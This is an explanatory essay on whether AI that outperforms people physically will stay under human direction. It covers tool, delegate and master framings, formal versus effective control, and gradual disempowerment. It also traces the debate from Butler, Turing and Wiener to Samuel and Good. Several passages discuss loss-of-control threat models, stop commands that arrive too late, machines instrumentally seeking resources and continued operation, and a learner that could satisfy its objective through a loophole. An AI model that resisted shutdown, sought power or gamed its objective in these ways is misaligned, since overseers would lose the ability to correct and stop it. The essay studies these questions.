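# Whether AI that outperforms people physically will stay under human direction

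## What it means for a machine to be a tool, a delegate or a master

Writers have argued since 1863 over whether machines that outperform people physically will stay under human direction. Many people expect machines to take over physical labour while humans keep deciding what work to do. Others think capable machines may come to set their own goals. A less familiar view is that people could lose direction of events even if machines only ever have goals that people gave them.

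The dispute is about *directive control*, the power to choose what a machine does, change the machine and stop it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control in nearly the same terms, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

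A tool does nothing until someone uses it. Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, gives the example of a person who opens a chatbot app, types a question, gets an answer and closes the app. An *agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. A delegate is an agent that acts for somebody who can withdraw its authority. A machine would be a master if it held directive control itself, so that nobody could overrule its choices in practice.

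### The tool view in steps

The *tool view* is the claim that machines will remain under human direction however far they surpass people in strength, speed or skill. It covers delegates as well as simple tools, because it concerns who directs the machine, not how much the machine does unaided. Nicholas Carr took this view in 2015, writing on the blog Rough Type that thinking machines will "continue to do the bidding of their human programmers".

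Writers who hold the view often rest it on human character. Provine (2015), in *Irrational Machines and Humans*, expected people to prevail through cunning, deception, suspicion and unpredictability, and saw no sign of trouble in keeping machines "on a leash". An article from 2018, the World Economic Forum's *Machines can't dream*, relies on more respectable traits: curiosity, creativity and flexibility. On its account automation frees people from dangerous and repetitive tasks, and machines do not set goals. Neither piece lays out a formal argument, but their reasons fit together into one:

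1. Machines will exceed people in strength, speed and physical skill.
2. Physical superiority does not by itself confer direction.
3. Direction needs curiosity, exploration and unpredictability.
4. Machines lack these traits.
5. So people stay in charge.

The claim that machines will exceed people physically is an empirical forecast, and it has already come true for many single tasks. It is a sound conceptual point that being stronger than people does not put a machine in charge of them. A crane can lift far more than its operator, but the operator decides what it lifts. Strength does affect how people can stop a machine, though. A supervisor can hold a porter back by the arm but cannot do the same to a machine weighing half a tonne, so the more machines outmatch people physically, the more human direction depends on being able to switch them off.

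The claim about curiosity, exploration and unpredictability is partly conceptual and partly empirical. As a conceptual matter, giving orders doesn't require any of these traits. A dull, predictable manager can give orders, and a traffic light directs thousands of drivers a day. A defender of the tool view can reply that engineers direct the drivers by means of the light. That is fair, but then people are in charge because they set the light's purpose, not because they are curious. The remaining claim is empirical. It holds that curious and inventive directors get better results and that organisations will therefore keep them.

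Whether machines lack the traits is also an empirical question, and the answer can change from year to year. Provine wrote that "we are far from" building unpredictable, Machiavellian robots, which describes the state of engineering in 2015. Anyone who claims that machines will remain tools "however far" they advance needs a reason to think they will always lack the traits.

Even if machines cannot direct a process, it does not follow that people will, because the process can run with nobody effectively directing it.

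Some defenders rely on engineering rather than on human traits such as curiosity. Toner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes future systems will stay under control because people set their objectives and guardrails and the systems cannot deviate from them. This argument depends on engineers being able to build such systems.

### Goals nobody gave, and control nobody holds

The *own-goals view* is the claim that sufficiently capable systems may come to pursue goals no human gave them. It depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. A delivery robot whose final goal is to deliver parcels has an instrumental goal of keeping its battery charged, even if no one told it to.

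*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to a system even when none of them is a final goal. It adds that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power. Researchers have disputed the point at length since 2008. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) defends the further possibility that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might change its final goal. Most of the literature Totschnig cites denies this, on the ground that a rational agent would not drop a final goal, since doing so is a bad way to achieve it. Totschnig replies that this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. Totschnig claims only that such a machine is possible, and does not suggest that anyone could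 build one at the time.

People might also lose control even if no machine has goals of its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both reasons weaken. Loss of influence over the economy can then spread to politics and culture, because whoever gains economic power can use it to shape policy and opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though no group of machines has conspired to seek power.

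Sienicki and Sienicki object that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, replacements for the machines and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The disagreement is therefore about whether these means of taking back control would still work by the time anybody wanted to use them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. A machine can also slip out of control by being erratic. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows for an AI that is "merely unpredictable but not goal-directed". Unpredictability makes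 a machine harder to direct but does not put it in charge, although Provine counted it among the traits that keep people on top.

### Formal authority and effective control

*Formal authority* is the recognised right to direct a system, whether or not anyone can use it in practice. *Effective control* is the practical ability to understand, correct and stop a system in time. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew a similar distinction for people in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separated the right to decide from "real authority", the effective control over decisions, and used a small model to show how someone can have one without the other.

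In the model a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects that look alike at the start. By spending effort, the superior learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her. An uninformed superior with an informed subordinate accepts his proposal, since a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His favourite project is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own enquiries, she can expect

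*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a boss is informed one time in ten (*E* = 0.1) and her subordinate is informed nine times in ten. He effectively decides whenever he is informed and she is not, which is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, though she holds the formal right to decide in all of them. Let *B*, the value to her of her preferred choice, be 100, and let *α* be the chance that his preferred choice is also hers. If *α* is 0.95, she expects about 87 and may never notice a problem. If *α* is 0.2, she expects about 26. Overload and urgency both lower *E*, so even a conscientious boss can end up approving whatever her subordinate recommends.

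If the machine is the subordinate, the own-goals view amounts to a worry that *α* is low, and passive loss of control to a worry that *E* is low. When *α* is high, a low *E* does little harm, so people have no everyday reason to keep checking.

In the model, the superior can always reverse a decision once she knows enough, but with real machines this may not be possible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent has already done something irreversible before asking, the exchange is "notification rather than control". It also notes that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a small error in carrying it out. There may also be no obvious moment to step in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that produce streams of tiny, low-stakes actions. These can add up to severe consequences, but reviewing them one by one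 would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

### Two definitions of autonomy

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous when it can operate without human guidance. Philosophers use the word in a stronger sense, which Totschnig traces to Immanuel Kant. For Kant, an autonomous being gives itself the law, and so decides for itself what its goal will be. Recent writers on AI have used the word in two ways.

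Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, follows the philosophers in distinguishing weak from strong autonomy. A system has weak autonomy if it chooses its own means to goals that others have set. It has strong autonomy if it sets its own goals and values and can revise them, which Yamada says requires a function for rebuilding its own standards of evaluation. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error that makes actions more likely when they earn a numerical reward. In Yamada's account, it falls short of strong autonomy because designers typically supply the reward.

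*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies an agent as delegated, wherever its goals came from, if somebody holds a mandate for it. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on that person's behalf, and the person can revoke it. An agent without a mandate is autonomous, even if people wrote its goals and then gave up authority over how it pursues them. A self-driving car is delegated as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

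The definitions give different results for a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Ferreira lists it as autonomous because it answers to nobody. By Yamada's criterion it is at most weakly autonomous, because the reward for winning came from outside the program. If a machine rewrote its own goals while its owner kept the right to overrule it, Yamada would call it strongly autonomous and Ferreira would call it delegated. Other writers combine the two criteria. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the highest of its three levels for AI that can develop its own objectives and also lacks responsible human oversight, so the scheme has no obvious place for a machine with only one of these features.

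Neither definition measures whether people can actually control the machine. Yamada's definition concerns the machine's goals, and the other concerns a mandate, which is a kind of entitlement. Ferreira treats the power to shut a machine down separately, as belonging to the owner even when the machine is autonomous.

### A delivery robot

Take a robot that carries 200 kilograms of parcels through a city, more than any porter could manage. The firm that runs it employs a dispatcher. The cases in the table differ in who picks the destination and the route, who may override the robot, and whether the override takes effect in time.

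| Case | Destination | Route | Who may override | In time? | Yamada | Ferreira | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | Dispatcher | Dispatcher | Dispatcher | Yes | Weak at most | Delegated system | Tool |
| Own route | Dispatcher | Robot | Dispatcher | Yes | Weak | Delegated agent | Delegate |
| Slow override | Dispatcher | Robot | Dispatcher | No | Weak | Delegated agent | Delegate on paper |
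| Own choice of customer | Robot | Robot | Dispatcher | Yes | Weak | Delegated agent | Delegate |
| Authority given up | Robot | Robot | Nobody, though the owner can cut the power | Power cut only | Weak | Autonomous agent | Independent but stoppable |
| New goal, working override | Robot | Robot | Dispatcher | Yes | Strong | Delegated agent | Delegate with its own aims |
| New goal, dead override | Robot | Robot | Dispatcher, on paper | No | Strong | Delegated agent | Master of its deliveries |

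On the fixed route, the robot doesn't weigh options, so Ferreira would call it a delegated system, like a thermostat, rather than an agent. Once the robot chooses its own route, it becomes a delegate, and the dispatcher is unlikely to miss any control she has lost.

The slow override changes neither author's classification. If the robot moves at two metres a second and the stop command takes four seconds to arrive, the robot travels eight metres in that time, enough to cross a road. The dispatcher still has the right to stop it, but she can't do so during the delay. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the overseer is able to act, which takes permission, skill and a correct picture of the situation, from whether an intervention is available and workable at that moment. Better training would improve the dispatcher's ability to act but would not shorten the delay.

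A delivery robot that picks its own customers is still pursuing the firm's goal if the firm told it to deliver as many parcels as possible, since each address is a means to that end. A robot with a new goal, such as mapping the city, might drive to the same address, and an observer on the pavement could not tell the two apart. To apply Yamada's definition, someone has to find out what the robot is pursuing, and to apply Ferreira's, someone has to read the paperwork. Effective control is easier to check, at least for one robot on an ordinary day, because someone can press stop and time how long the robot takes to halt.

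The test is less informative once a city depends on the machines. Suppose a fleet of these robots carries all the medicine to the hospitals, and the porters have found other work. The dispatcher can stop every robot within a second, but she never does, because patients would go without their drugs. The robots have no goals beyond those the firm gave them. Under the EU code's wording she has not lost control, since she can still shut them down. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, reserves "loss of control" for systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Whether the fleet meets that definition depends on whether the dispatcher still has control when stopping the robots would deprive patients of their medicine.

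## Butler, Turing, Wiener and Samuel on whether machines can escape their makers' purposes (1863–1965)

The worry that people might be able to stop their machines, but only by doing themselves too much harm, is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, raised it on 13 June 1863 in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. Writing less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler treated machines as a new kind of life that had evolved from the lever to the steam engine and was improving far faster than any animal.

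### Rule without a revolt

Butler expanded the argument in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). People copy the machines that work well and scrap the others, so machines improve much as species do. Machines need people in order to reproduce, but red clover needs bumblebees to pollinate it, and we still say that clover reproduces. More and more people earn their living by building, fuelling and repairing machines, and everyone comes to rely on what the machines produce. Anyone who stops improving machinery while others carry on loses to them. In the end, people become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought the machines would treat people well because they would need people to look after them.

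People can come to serve machines without any machine rebelling. Butler ended the letter by calling for the destruction of all machines, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. In *Erewhon*, he gave the smaller example of an engine driver who can stop the train at any time, but chooses to do so only at places other people have fixed or when something blocks the line. The driver has effective control of the engine but almost no say in whether trains run.

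It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this. Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin look absurd. Butler denied it and wrote to Darwin that his real target was Joseph Butler's 1736 theological work, *The Analogy of Religion*, and its way of arguing from analogy.

The weak part of Butler's argument is his analogy with evolution. People choose which machines to copy and prefer useful, manageable ones, much as breeders made dogs obedient, whereas nobody selected wild animals for their usefulness. Butler could have answered that buyers choose machines one at a time, each for a good reason, and that nobody chooses the combined result. His point about dependence does not need the analogy, and recent accounts of gradual disempowerment rely on a similar point.

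Butler also put the view that machines are tools into the novel. A second Erewhonian author argues that machines are extra limbs, so a man digging with a spade has a longer forearm. The Erewhonians side with the first author and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" (from the Czech *robota*, forced labour), depicts a revolt by artificial workers. The robots are made from synthetic living matter, and a company sells them by the thousand to do the world's physical work. They kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The revolt results from the robots' new aims as well as their strength and numbers. They developed these aims because one of the company's scientists altered some of them to be more like people, without foreseeing the result.

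### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace gave the main reason for thinking that no machine could acquire aims of its own 20 years before Butler wrote. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s but never completed. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If that is true of all machines, the own-goals view is false, and machines could come to dominate people only in Butler's way, by making people dependent on them.

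The mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine could think for itself, but that this did not show machines never could. He added that the Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other machine that works in separate steps. If any such machine can learn, the Engine could have too, with the right program.

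Turing then considered a version of the objection that says a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because his hurried calculations of what they would do were wrong. He thought the objection relied on a common mistake, the assumption that someone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will do after a million steps. In answer to a different objection, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict the next one.

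This shows that a machine can be hard to predict, but not that it has a purpose of its own. The Manchester program did exactly what Turing had written. Turing imagined a critic saying that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He thought this objection led back to the question of consciousness, and did not pursue it further.

Turing's third reply, on learning, is the most important for the question of control. He proposed writing a simple program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely. This is an early description of reinforcement learning. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox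 for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate with a machine only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the machine cannot exceed the number of signals. Twenty such signals can single out at most one pattern of behaviour from 2²⁰, or about a million. A task such as reciting a long poem allows far more patterns than that, so twenty signals would not determine which one the machine learns. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language as well.

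Turing explained how a machine can change its rules even though its rules fix everything it does. Its permanent rules determine how it revises other, more modest rules that hold only for a time. He compared the temporary rules to the Constitution of the United States. Lovelace's statement therefore remains true of the permanent rules, which a person wrote, but it is little help in predicting how the machine will behave after its education. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict to some extent what the pupil would do.

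### Turing on the radio

Turing drew a more alarming conclusion the following year in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. He questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you, and described how to bring up a machine that would.

Turing's machine would keep a record of its experiences and look up what had worked before. A schoolmaster would teach it without knowing how it worked inside, while a mechanic who did know would maintain it but take no part in the teaching. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would tend to repeat choices that led to pleasure and avoid those that led to pain. In time, it would come to treat other conditions as desirable because they had so often accompanied pleasure. Signs of anger in the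 schoolmaster might also become enough to correct it, so that he could stop pressing the pain key.

Turing also wanted a random element, a tape of noughts and ones in equal numbers that would settle some of the machine's choices, so its upbringing would not fully determine its behaviour. He saw this partly as a convenience for the experimenter, who could fake some of the choices to steer the machine's development. If ten faked choices produced an especially good machine, about one in 1,024 machines left to chance would make the same ten choices and do as well. The tape doesn't supply an aim, and faking the choices gave the experimenter another means of control.

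Towards the end, Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip people. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to "take control" at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

Turing did not fully support his conclusion. Even if machines become cleverer than people, it does not follow that they will direct people, any more than it would if they became stronger. In *Erewhon*, dependence is what connects ability with control, but Turing didn't argue that people would become dependent on machines. His account of the pleasure key contains part of another answer, because a machine that has learned to seek things associated with pleasure is seeking things that nobody listed for it. He did not say that this would set it against its schoolmaster. In another BBC talk that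 May, he accepted that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that people should feel humbled even then.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied several of the missing steps. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put into it. He thought people inferred from this that humans could always interfere with a machine and change its policy, and had dismissed Butler's predictions on that ground. Wiener rejected both the belief and the inference. He accepted that the machines of Butler's day were less dangerous because they involved only power, but said that newer machines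 also did some thinking and communicating.

His first piece of evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to such things as the number of pieces it has and how freely they can move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews its past games to find which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines could show "a marked superiority" over the person who had programmed them, although they were still clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that they had escaped the *completely* effective control of their maker, but he did not say that they had escaped it altogether.

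Wiener's argument about speed does not depend on machines being intelligent. He granted that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but they may need far longer to understand what it is doing than it needs to do it. People can then criticize the machine's actions too late to prevent the damage, just as a driver can see a wall too late to brake.

Wiener added that being able to stop a machine is no use to someone who does not know that it needs stopping. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they send back no information about where the limbs are. In his industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

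The loss in a case like this is roughly the rate of unwanted output multiplied by the time before someone intervenes. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell and the owner notices after 180 days, there are 1.8 million surplus bottles. If faster machinery makes the daily surplus ten times as large, the owner must notice within 18 days to keep the total from exceeding 1.8 million. Wiener claimed more generally that human understanding must speed up in step with machines if people are to prevent disasters.

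The factory owner had formal authority throughout and the machine never resisted, but it pursued a purpose that left out something the owner cared about. Wiener found the same pattern in folk tales and ghost stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also gave a military example. Programmers can't train a machine for nuclear war on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the game's scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points by sacrificing the country's survival.

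Wiener's argument about slavery comes closer to suggesting a machine with a will, which none of the arguments so far requires. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and wholly obedient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He reasoned that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. He wrote that as machines come to work at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer.

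This is the weakest part of the paper. A Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, such as a wish to be free, and his intelligence helped him act on them. So the example doesn't show that intelligence produces such wishes, but it does show how a master can lose effective control to an adviser, even a loyal one, whose reasoning he can't follow. That reading fits the rest of the paper better. Wiener also thought the human brain would remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time, although that level might keep rising.

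Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, disagreed with Wiener about what it meant. *Science*, which had published Wiener's paper in May 1960, printed Samuel's reply that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel denies that a machine is a genie, works by magic or has a will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has laid down. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he says, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He thinks anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that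 the human will is an illusion.

The choice between believing in magic and calling the will an illusion is less forced than it looks. People's aims come from heredity, upbringing and experience, none of which involves magic, yet most of us call those aims our own. A philosopher can think that human actions have ordinary physical causes without concluding that the will is an illusion. Turing had made a related point in 1950, when he asked how anyone could be certain that their original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If aims with outside causes can belong to a person, Samuel needs a further reason why they could never belong to a machine.

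Samuel also misses much of Wiener's case when he denies that machines are genies. Wiener used the genie as an example of literal-mindedness, and the bottle factory fails because it follows its instructions exactly. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are close to instrumental goals. Someone can agree that they all derive from the programmer's instructions and still fear some of them. For example, filling a warehouse with bottles is a subsidiary intention of a factory told to maximise output.

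Samuel gave a strong answer to anyone who thinks that learning by itself gives a machine a will, and he held to it for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described it as a way of delegating problems that ought to go to machines. The public was less sure, and Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened with the ancient fear that man-made devices would overwhelm their makers.

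Samuel returned to the argument two decades later, when the mathematician Pesi Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952 about the future of automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived long enough to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

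In his comments, Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be much simpler than brains. By 1981 chip-makers expected to put a million circuit elements on a square centimetre, and Samuel conceded that the gap had narrowed. He still kept Wiener's earlier conclusion that machines have no independent will or purpose, and that their dangers are those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That description fits the bottle factory rather well, and on this point Wiener may have changed his mind between 1952 and 1960 less than Samuel supposed.

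The absence of a catastrophe by 1981 counts against predictions of one by then, but Wiener's paper gave no date. His warnings applied only to machines that act faster than people can supervise them, and by 1981 few machines had been in charge of anything important at that speed.

### What the checkers program learned

Samuel's own program is a better test, because he described it in detail before the quarrel began. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat its programmer. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

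The program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine, and chose the move with the best guaranteed result. The score was a weighted sum:

*S* = *P* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆

*P* measures the advantage in pieces. Each *x* measures some other feature, such as control of the centre, and each *w* is the weight on that feature. The program drew its 16 features from a list of 38 and kept the other 22 in reserve.

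The program practised by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. Alpha changed its weights during the game by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking ahead from its next turn. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in Alpha's favour had probably deserved more weight. A feature that repeatedly proved the least informative went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it unstuck.

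The weights changed a great deal during the first 28 games. At least 20 different features ranked first at some point, and two of them later returned to first place with their signs reversed, so the program now counted as a fault what it had earlier counted as a merit. By the end, people who played it described it as a better-than-average player. Samuel then made the learning steadier, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

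An invented example shows what changing the weights can do. Mobility here is the number of squares the machine's pieces can move to. Move A gains one piece but loses three units of mobility, while move B gains two units of mobility and no pieces. If a piece counts for 6 and a unit of mobility for 1, A scores 6 − 3 = 3 and B scores 2, so the program plays A.

Samuel fixed the value of a piece himself and did not let learning change it. The program could change the weight on mobility, though, and it kept such weights at powers of two. Experience might, for example, double the mobility weight.

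| Weight on a piece | Weight on mobility | Score of A | Score of B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

The program chooses A only as long as a piece is worth more than five units of mobility. The last row shows that a program allowed to lower a piece's value from 6 to 4 would also switch to B. In Samuel's actual run, plain mobility was eventually discarded, and the feature with the highest weight after 42 games combined mobility with control of the centre.

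Samuel chose the game, the features, the value of a piece and the method of learning that led to move B, but he did not choose the weight of 2 and couldn't have known it without playing the games. If he would have played A himself, the program's move goes against his judgement about checkers but not his purpose, because the program rates B as a better way to win. By Yamada's criterion this is weak autonomy.

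The fixed value of a piece in Samuel's checkers program is strong evidence for his side. He pointed out that if a programmer reversed the value's sign, the program would play to lose its pieces, and practice would only make it better at "give-away" checkers. Learning would not correct or replace the aim. He called the sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

Wiener could have used the same fact. If the sign had been wrong by mistake, learning would have made the program better and better at the wrong game. Samuel addressed a subtler version of this problem in a footnote. Alpha learned by making its present score agree with its later one, so it could have achieved perfect agreement, without learning anything about checkers, by giving weight only to something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program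 to count pieces, but he had to notice the loophole first. Anyone who relies on a machine's intentions deriving from its programmer's has to hope that the programmer has noticed every loophole. Since 2016, researchers have run experiments that test directly for unintended goals.

Samuel's checkers program supports his side of the argument about control. He limited its thinking time to about 30 seconds a move, had it print its leading weights frequently, and could manually return it to an earlier state if the learning went wrong. Nothing outside the game was at stake. Wiener's argument about speed concerns machines that act on the world faster than anyone can check them, and checkers at this pace hardly tests it. Samuel also chose a task with definite rules and a definite goal, and admitted that many economically important problems have no such rules. It is harder to write down a machine's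 purpose for those problems.

Later results made the program's play look less impressive. Samuel's 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described it as much improved but still unable to outplay checker masters. In a draft epilogue in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1983) admitted that even players below master level had found its limitations and could lead it into positions that it played very badly. He called its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes the program as a milestone that fell short of its reputation, and says that reputation created a false impression that checkers was a solved game. Researchers at Alberta solved it in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

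The program's weakness has little bearing on the dispute. Wiener needed only the claim that a machine could beat its own programmer, which Samuel himself had reported. Samuel's claim that the machine pursued its programmer's goal would have been just as true if it had been world champion. The two men were mostly talking about different things. Samuel was right that the goal came from him, but Wiener was asking whether someone who gives a machine a goal can foresee how it will pursue that goal and intervene in time.

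### Good's condition

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he predicted that a good enough machine would design a better one, setting off an "explosion" in which people would hand all the problems of science over to machines. He wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

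Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, also responded to Lovelace's objection. He recalled a cliché from computing conferences, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do except when it goes wrong. He thought this had been useful to tell beginners but was becoming less convincing now that computers played checkers and proved theorems. He proposed saying that a machine had made a judgement whenever its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. Because this definition depends only on what people fail to understand, a machine can make judgements in Good's sense without having aims of its own.

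In the same essay, Good imagined cheap robots doing so much work that they caused unemployment. The robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be in a few large central machines that designed the robots and communicated with them continually. People would therefore have formal authority over every robot, but their effective control would depend on the central machines. Good wanted there eventually to be only one central machine, under the United Nations. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

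Three years later, his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

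I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later writers have dropped this condition, but Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes the sentence in full.

Good assumed, then, that people would not work out how to control the machine themselves and would have to ask it. A docile machine might well give good advice, but people would need the advice most if the machine were not docile, and then they would have no reason to trust it. They could not easily check the advice either, since by definition the machine would be better than they are at checking it. So they would need some evidence of its docility from another source before it designed its successors. Good left open in *Speculations* how they might get it.

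Good became less hopeful with age. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction".

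## Whether human unpredictability keeps people in charge (from 1953)

Good feared machines that would surpass people at every intellectual activity. One reply is that people would not have to outthink such machines, because people are too irrational for a machine to predict. Robert Provine, a psychologist who studied yawning, laughter and other odd human behaviour, made this case in a 2015 essay for the website Edge. He argued that disreputable traits such as vengefulness and deceit "befuddle less flexible and imaginative entities". He added that irrational acts help people escape ruts and find creative solutions, and that people who live in groups pool their intelligence.

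The argument seems to be that a machine could beat people only if it could predict them, and that people are too erratic for that. Provine gave no measurements, but since 1953 researchers have been measuring how well machines predict people. Experiments on prediction can't settle whether being unpredictable would keep people in charge.

The answer also depends on what "unpredictable" means. A coin toss is unpredictable because it is random, so a complete record of past tosses does not help anyone guess the next. A person can also be unpredictable by doing something new. A porter choosing between the stairs and the lift might instead lower the parcel from a window on a rope, an option the observer had not listed. Or behaviour may follow rules too complex for the observer to model. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places complex systems between a clock, which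 anyone can predict accurately, and dice. Small errors in measuring such a system can grow until long-range forecasts fail, and interactions between its parts can magnify or damp a disturbance.

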